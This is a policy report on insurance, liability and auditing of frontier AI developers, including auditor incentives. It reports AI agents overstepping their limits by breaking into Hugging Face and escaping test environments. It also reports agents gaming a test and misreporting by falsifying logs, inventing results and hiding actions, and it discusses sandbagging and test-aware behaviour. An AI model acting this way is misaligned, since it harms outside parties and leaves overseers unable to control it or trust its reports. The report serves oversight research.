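OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive can help a company put money aside and may buy some cover from outside insurers. But if a developer puts $1 billion into a captive that bears the whole risk, an accident that uses up that money still costs the group $1 billion. In that case, the developer's managers also have no independent insurer to satisfy.

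Developers limit their losses through contracts too. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $2 million in that period could recover at most $2 million, even if a faulty model cost it $100 million. The big developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims, but other risks stay with the customer, which knows less about the model than the developer does and may have lost its own insurance cover.

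Such a contract cannot limit claims by people who never signed it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help defend the wider AI community. OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS wrote about it. Whether insurance covers an event like this may depend on the policy's exact wording. Some technology policies cover the acts of a "user", and if that means an employee or contractor, they may not cover an AI agent that acts on its own.

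### Why insurers avoid catastrophes

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but few AI claims so far are useful for this. A false answer by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Neither figure helps an insurer estimate the damage from an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Developers may also restrict access to their most dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This protects the public but leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk", in the words of the insurance broker Gallagher Re.

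Besides studying past AI accidents, insurers can model how a loss might occur, as they do for hurricanes and nuclear accidents. Trout finds that they are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought of, even when the data are poor, but that surprises such as the September 11 attacks have cost them dearly. Research that identifies new ways for AI to go wrong could therefore help insurers before any of those accidents happen.

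AI can also cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $25 million, and each client has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay about 10 claims a year, or $250 million, and will very rarely pay more than 20. But if all 1,000 clients use the same model and the claims would all come from a single shared defect, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $25 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year.

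A disaster caused directly by one developer might produce only one claim, but that claim could be enormous. The US property and casualty insurance industry has about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses. That money also has to cover homes, cars and factories, so insurers will not risk a large share of it on one AI company.

Unsettled law makes it even harder to price coverage. A court might hold the developer liable, or the business that used the model, or neither. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, though its updated product liability law covers software and AI. In the US, courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in AI development. The SAFE AI Act's rule on harm to third parties would make developers' responsibility clearer, but could make insurers less willing to cover them if the possible losses were too hard to estimate.

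Some harms cannot be insured against. If humanity went extinct, no payment could compensate for the loss, and nobody would be left to claim one. Insurance could still help indirectly if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also made extinction less likely.

### Compulsory cover and industry pools

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout also supports compulsory cover, but warns that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If thousands of businesses had to buy $100 million of cover for every kind of AI harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes, give each client little attention and wait to learn the right price from claims. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover.

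Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, at least about $2 billion each, against specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and captives (insurers owned by the developers themselves) would not count. Commercial insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of this risk at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout, or $18–30 million for $300 million of cover. Trout expects few or no insurers to offer more than $500 million, so the developers would have to form a pool or the government would have to make insurers form one.

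In the worked example, requiring $2 billion of cover makes a developer willing to spend only $10 million more on halving its risk. The case for the requirement therefore depends mainly on what the insurer demands before it grants cover. If a single insurer covered all the frontier developers, it could require the same precaution from each. None would then fall behind the others by taking it, which would ease the prisoner's dilemma between them.

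An insurer could also slow the industry even if it couldn't judge each company's safety. It might base premiums on something easy to measure, as some cyber insurers do with the size of a client's business. A premium based on sales would discourage rapid deployment, and one based on the computing power used for training would discourage rapid development. But careful and careless developers of the same size would pay the same, so neither premium would reward safety.

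Developers can currently carry on without insurance, but if the law required cover before a company could train or use a frontier model, an insurer could halt the work by refusing to provide it. A requirement that applied only at release would come too late for accidents during testing, such as OpenAI's. The public might reasonably object to a private insurer deciding whether AI development may continue, especially if the developer had no way to appeal.

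Developers could form a mutual insurer, which would have an advantage over an ordinary one because its owners understand the technology. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators involve mutuals. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds that pooling cover removes competition between insurers, so no rival can benefit from the insurers' safety research. That partly answers Abraham and Schwarcz's objection.

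Suppose five developers form a pool that splits the cost of any accident equally, and each has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion loss. If one of them halves its risk, the expected saving is $100 million, of which the other four receive $80 million, so they have a strong reason to inspect it and push it to be careful. But the developer keeps only $20 million, so unless the pool charges riskier members more, it will weaken their own reason to be careful.

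The members might also prefer weak standards, or use their rules to keep newcomers out. If the mutual told members to delay their models, it could face the same antitrust problems as other agreements to slow down. The state could instead require established insurers to form the pool. These insurers would have less reason to protect the AI industry, though they would probably charge more and know less about the technology.

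### State backing

Governments have often stepped in where insurers would not. Britain created Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombs in London led insurers to withdraw terrorism cover, and the US passed a law creating a similar scheme in 2002. CSIS suggests preparing a federal scheme for AI that would pay only after developers and insurers had paid a large share. A July 2026 report by AIUC, Aon (an insurance broker) and others sketches such an arrangement, with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

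Government backing helps victims get paid and can persuade private insurers to offer some cover, but it makes developers more careful only if they pay for the risk they create. The same July report warns that the American terrorism insurance scheme works as a subsidy and cites evidence that it causes moral hazard. A government could charge developers a premium for its backing, and charge more to those with weaker safeguards, but officials would find the risk as hard to measure as insurers do. CSIS recommends collecting data on AI incidents before Congress decides how much the government should cover.

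### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, a court would award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the larger danger.

The developer in the earlier example has $10 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss, so it could not pay $90 billion of that loss. If there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe, it has a 20% chance of a near miss each year. If a court charged it $4.5 billion in punitive damages for each near miss ($90 billion ÷ 20), it would expect to pay $900 million a year. A precaution that halved the chance of both near misses and catastrophes would save it an expected $450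 million a year in punitive damages and $50 million in losses to its own assets. The total equals the $500 million benefit to society, so the developer would now be willing to spend $200 million on the precaution.

The calculation works without an insurer or a $30 billion policy, but the court would need to know how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If the true number were 100 instead of 20, the right charge would be only $0.9 billion. The method also fails if the worst disasters come without warning, or if developers learn to prevent small accidents but not large ones.

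US courts would probably not award such sums under current law. Punitive damages normally require especially bad conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Punitive damages for a near miss that did $10 million of damage would therefore usually be less than $100 million, far below $4.5 billion. Legislators could create a separate penalty for near misses, though developers would probably challenge a very large one in court.

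A heavy penalty would also give developers a reason to hide near misses, which insurers need to know about to set sensible prices. Aviation deals with this by giving pilots some protection from punishment when they report their own mistakes. CSIS proposes a similar confidential database for AI, with compulsory reporting of severe incidents. A near-miss penalty could work alongside such a database if developers that reported promptly paid much less than those that concealed an incident. Someone with access to developers' internal records would still have to find hidden incidents.

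## What auditors of AI companies can see, judge and stop

An auditor with access to internal records could look for incidents that a developer has hidden. Much of the public evidence about such work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In 2026 its staff worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. They learned far more than an ordinary user could, but the companies limited what the staff could publish.

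### Testing a model, verifying a claim and auditing a company

Anyone who can use a model can test it, for example by asking it to write working attack code and counting how often it succeeds. METR has tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Such tests show how a model behaves under test conditions, but not how its developer uses it.

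Verification means checking whether a particular statement is true. To check a developer's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model, a verifier needs to know which chips ran and for how long, and can't learn this by questioning the model.

An audit goes further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor therefore checks both whether the company does what it says and whether that is good enough. Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could benefit if auditing spreads. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and others work at METR and at companies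 that insure or certify AI products.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that testing only released models can miss most of the danger. About 95% of the OpenAI agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rest ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the exercise.

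Security can also fail where outsiders can't see it. A developer may protect its public service well but store its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

Auditors also can't learn how managers make decisions from a model's answers. Before the attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email about poor monitoring. An auditor would have needed to interview staff or read internal messages to find this out.

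### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What may stay hidden | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
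| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Negligence; favourable test results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company has not disclosed | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
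| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively lying. AAL-4 is meant to work even against determined cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the US and China might need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards.

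They recommend AAL-1 as the starting level for all frontier AI, which they define as models no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. A company might count as a leading developer, for example, if it has produced a model within three months of the best in the past year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They considered AAL-3 very difficult then and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible in 2027.

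A large developer should easily be able to afford an audit. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $50 billion in annual sales 0.01% of its revenue. The company might object much more strongly to opening its training records to outsiders, or to waiting months for the result, than to the price.

### One safety claim under two audits

Suppose a developer claims that monitoring software watches every AI agent it uses in-house and stops any that attacks an outside system.

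An AAL-1 auditor has three weeks. The developer supplies a description of the attack-blocking software, an interview with the manager in charge and one agent system to test. The auditor stages 200 attacks, and the software stops 196. The auditor can report that the software usually works on this system and has no glaring faults, but must rely on the developer's word that it covers every agent.

An AAL-3 auditor can check that part of the claim. Every agent uses computing power, so the auditor compares records of the developer's chip activity with the monitoring logs and finds five kinds of agent that nobody was monitoring. Internal messages show that a research team asked to switch off the monitoring software because it slowed an experiment, and that a director agreed. The auditor then knows that the claim is false and who made the decision. When the developer introduces a new model, the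 auditor's findings lapse until someone checks again.

An AAL-2 auditor would check a sample, and could easily miss the problem. If the developer uses 200 kinds of agent and the auditor picks 10 at random, there is a 77% chance that the sample includes none of the five unmonitored ones. Picking 100 reduces that chance to 3% but takes ten times the work. If the developer chooses the sample, even 100 may include none of the five.

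Even with full access, auditors could not be sure that the software would stop a more capable agent trying to evade it. To test that, someone has to attack the software. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, as listed in October 2026 in METR's *Updates*.

### Evaluators inside the company

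Amodei's embedded evaluators would stay much longer than that. In September 2026, he said they would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. The bank supervisors he cites as a precedent can demand records, and their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice.

Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The team's six evaluators have company computers, office space and almost as much freedom to use internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting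 firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can make METR remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR may tell readers that Anthropic had something removed and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

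The evaluators have no known power to delay a release. Amodei's description of their role does not include approving models, and no government agency backs them. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they could tell Anthropic's managers and publish their conclusion, but the managers would decide whether to release it.

OpenAI has also agreed to host embedded evaluators, but the visits it is known to have allowed so far have lasted days or weeks.

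### What outside evaluators have found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its first study across several companies, assessed the risk that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might lose control of the AI agents they were using in-house. The companies let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

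METR published this in May and gave each company a private report. OpenAI therefore had outside evidence of this kind of behaviour before the July attack on Hugging Face, but was not obliged to act on it.

After the attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and many had accidentally been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some had falsified parts of their own activity records, though METR found only small-scale cases.

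OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry and its planned fixes. METR could therefore explain a good deal about what the agents had done, but much less about why OpenAI had failed to prevent it. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

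At Anthropic, METR has mostly checked the company's own risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

A later review was more critical. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR then reviewed a revised version and said it expected Anthropic to make the same changes to the public version.

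METR also checked Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in the pace of progress to help define the models covered by its promises to delay. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's best estimate was just under two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to the policy's threshold.

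METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The terms of METR's access varied:

| Assessment | Time and access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| In-house agents at four companies, spring 2026 | A one-month assessment period; internal models and non-public evidence | Each company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
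| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, August 2026 | Three people on site for six days; about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Extensive internal data, including the private risk report | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

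### Why good access still leaves doubt

Few people have the skills for this work, and the amount of material can overwhelm those who do. Many of the 1,300 records from the OpenAI incident ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If the records averaged 3 million tokens, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need almost a century to read them all.

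The investigators therefore had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events uncritically. It noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have caught them. Using the agents let three people learn a lot in a short time, but they had to trust a system like the one they were investigating.

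Secrecy makes the results harder for others to check. Anthropic said its redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That concern is reasonable, especially to people who want AI to advance more slowly. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported, but another team cannot repeat an assessment without seeing the evidence.

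An evaluator who has read the unredacted text can at least check whether the company's redactions are reasonable. METR (2026) did this for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, judging the redactions against four criteria. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full text of an audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

Even an auditor who can run as many tests as it likes can only put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. Suppose an auditor gives a model 3,000 realistic tasks and it never attacks an outside system. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the model would attack in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such tasks. If the developer runs a million similar tasks a day, that still allows for up to 1,000 attacks a day. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without an attack.

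This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. But a model may recognise a test and behave better, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Results can also be misleading if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, because the model may have learned only to pass those tests. Auditors can look for signs of these problems in the model's inner workings and training history, which is one reason they need access to more than the finished product.

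Auditors also have no agreed pass mark. In the example, nobody has settled whether a developer should accept one attack in a million tasks or one in a billion. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, giving a personal view, thinks talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra still sees a valuable role for outside evaluators, but wants them and the companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can develop the missing standards.

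There is no agreed threshold for how safe an AI model must be, and this limits some checks more than others. An auditor can still establish that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But deciding whether the company should release the model requires a judgment about acceptable risk, on which two honest auditors could disagree.

### What happens after a bad report

A company may respond to criticism by correcting its report, as METR expected Anthropic to do after METR's critical review, published in May. Better reporting can help outsiders and may lead managers to reconsider a decision, but it does not make the model itself safer. Anthropic released new models in November, the same month METR published its doubts about the early-warning threshold. METR had judged the earlier models' catastrophic risk to be low, so it did not use its review to call for a stop, but Anthropic could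 have gone ahead even if METR had done so.

A company could also lose customers, investors or staff after a bad report, or its insurer could charge it more. If the report showed that the company had broken an agreement to slow down, rivals might speed up again. Under the White House Accord, a board committee should make sure managers act on an auditor's findings. These pressures work best when the report is clear and specific. If the evaluators write that the risk is probably low but that they cannot disclose the main evidence, a customer has little reason to cancel a contract.

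Critics doubt that evaluators can restrain a company that can ask them to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the evaluator METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR could hire more people and keep those with close ties to Anthropic off the work, but only a law or a binding contract could give it authority over Anthropic.

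METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no payment from the companies for its assessments. In the report on OpenAI, METR acknowledged worrying that a harsh investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It said this worry had influenced some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, but that it stood by its substantive findings. The admission is credible because it doesn't serve METR's interests, and it shows how relying on voluntary access can affect a report even when the company doesn't pay for it.

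An auditor can put some pressure on a company that withholds information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. They also see auditing as a complement to regulation. Private auditors would do most of the work, while governments would set minimum requirements for them and punish negligent ones.

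## What happens when the inspected company pays the inspector

Under the White House Accord, six companies are each to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that writes a damaging report may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Credit-rating agencies and pollution auditors have worked under the same conflict of interest for decades, and researchers have measured its effect on their reports.

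### When reputation keeps an auditor honest

An auditor that clears an unsafe company keeps a client, but may lose the others if the truth comes out. Suppose an auditor has 10 equally valuable clients and finds a serious fault at one of them. An honest report has a 50% chance of losing that client. A false report keeps the client, but if anyone discovers the lie, all 10 leave. Honesty then costs the auditor half a client on average, while lying costs 10 clients multiplied by the chance of discovery, d. Honesty pays at least as well if

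10 × d ≥ 0.5, which means d ≥ 5%.

The auditor needs a stronger fear of discovery if it has fewer clients, or if a client can replace it more easily:

| Number of clients | Discovery needed if an honest report has a 50% chance of losing the client | Discovery needed if the chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 25% | 45% |

Reputation therefore works best when false reports are discovered quickly, when the people who rely on them punish the auditor, and when the auditor has a lot of future business to lose. It also helps if clients want a report that others will believe. A developer whose insurer ignores reports from lenient auditors has a reason to hire a strict one.

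Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Because there are only about five frontier developers, each would make up a large part of a specialist auditor's business. And if an auditor wrongly reports that a catastrophe is very unlikely, years may pass before anyone can tell.

### Credit ratings after a third agency entered

A credit-rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, but the investors who use it for free want it to be accurate. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business. Then Fitch, a smaller rival, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

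*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that competition from Fitch made ratings worse, though many policymakers had expected more competition to improve them. The paper compared industries in which Fitch had grown at different rates. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

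Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something other than competition might explain the pattern. Fitch could have grown where defaults were harder to predict, but defaults could be predicted from companies' accounts at least as well in those industries. Borrowers also had little chance to shop around for a higher rating, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting.

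Borrowers have more power over ratings of complex securities, such as bundles of mortgages, because they can withhold the information an agency needs. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that the market in some sectors "actually penalizes quality" by giving work to the agency that demands the least protection for investors. AI developers can also withhold information, so an auditor they dislike may be unable to do the audit.

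Competition can sometimes raise standards. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which it improved the work of stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly and whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Competing AI verifiers might also do good work if insurers or customers chose them, but they would have a reason to compete by being lenient if developers chose them.

### The Gujarat experiment

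The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the results to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the regulator can disqualify auditors who cheat.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 in the reformed system for two years and left 240 in the usual one. The reform had four parts:

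1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000, less than a proper audit cost.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

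Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants in the usual system. They found that auditors often made up results just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, while the repeat readings put only 41% within it. The reform made false reports much rarer but did not end them:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
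|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the reformed system. This difference also suggests that the old reports were false because of the auditors' incentives, not a lack of skill.

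About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted less than those in the usual system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the usual system accounted for part of this difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

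The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Those plants probably cut the most because an honest report was most likely to get them punished. Plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold received a closure warning or lost their electricity or water in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. This is a problem for frontier AI in the US, where no official has clear authority to act on an unfavorable audit.

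All four parts of the reform applied to the same plants, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. A higher fee without repeat checks might only give auditors more money for the same false report. Repeat checks would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditor, because auditors known for leniency would attract more business.

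Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and had a benefit of $7,300. They tested it for only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking over a longer period.

### Eight announced visits to an implant factory

Audits can also fail when the auditor does not look hard enough. In the EU, manufacturers of riskier medical devices choose and pay a private certifier, known as a notified body. The German company TÜV Rheinland did this work for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested, according to the EU's Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017).

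In 2010, French government inspectors discovered that PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received its products. PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, so the case is weaker evidence than Gujarat that fees corrupt reports. But a certifier that competes for clients has little reason to check more than the law requires. The court held that the law at the time did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits or test the product. The EU has since required them to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

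PIP went bankrupt, so some patients sued TÜV Rheinland. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in 2017, while a French appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Certifiers had worked for years without knowing how much they could owe if they issued a certificate carelessly.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a yearly audit for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The employer hires the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to examine the software and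 what evidence to collect.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18. Many of the others may still have been obeying the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. A tool meets that test if the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor, for example, but not if the score is one of several equally weighted factors. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them.

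The published results were suspiciously good. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from each group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a related study, people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then refused to publish it.

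Employers had a reason to hide bad results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't break any city rule, but rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day per violation.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

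The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, helped by more money and staff.

### Five choices for AI audits

These cases suggest how to design audits of frontier developers, and present arrangements fall well short:

| Choice | What the evidence favours | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
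|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Someone other than the developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | A common fund, at a fixed fee that covers the work | The developer under the Accord; donors for METR |
| Who rechecks? | A skilled second team, on a random sample | Nobody does so routinely |
| Who may publish? | The auditor | It varies, and developers can remove sensitive material |
| Who is liable for a false report? | The auditor, if careless or dishonest | Largely untested |

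Random selection needs several auditors who can do the same job, but few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer. An auditor may also need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping the same auditor for more than a year where this learning is expensive. A public body could, for example, assign an auditor for three years and then choose a different one.

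A common fund would be cheap for companies of this size. If five developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, and rechecks added $5 million in total, the fund would need $30 million a year, or $6 million from each developer. The developers would still provide the money, but none could withhold its share to punish a strict auditor.

Rechecking an AI audit is harder than rechecking one in Gujarat, where a college could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has no such limit, but a second team could still check facts, such as whether the auditor had examined the records it cited or whether repeating a test gave the same result. That team would need enough expertise to avoid New York City's mistake. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage proposes a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of American financial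 auditors. The AI body would pay better than government and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

New York's experience is a reason not to let developers decide which audits to publish. An auditor could send the full report to a public authority and publish a version without trade secrets. If the authority also announced each audit when it began, the public could tell if a report was never published.

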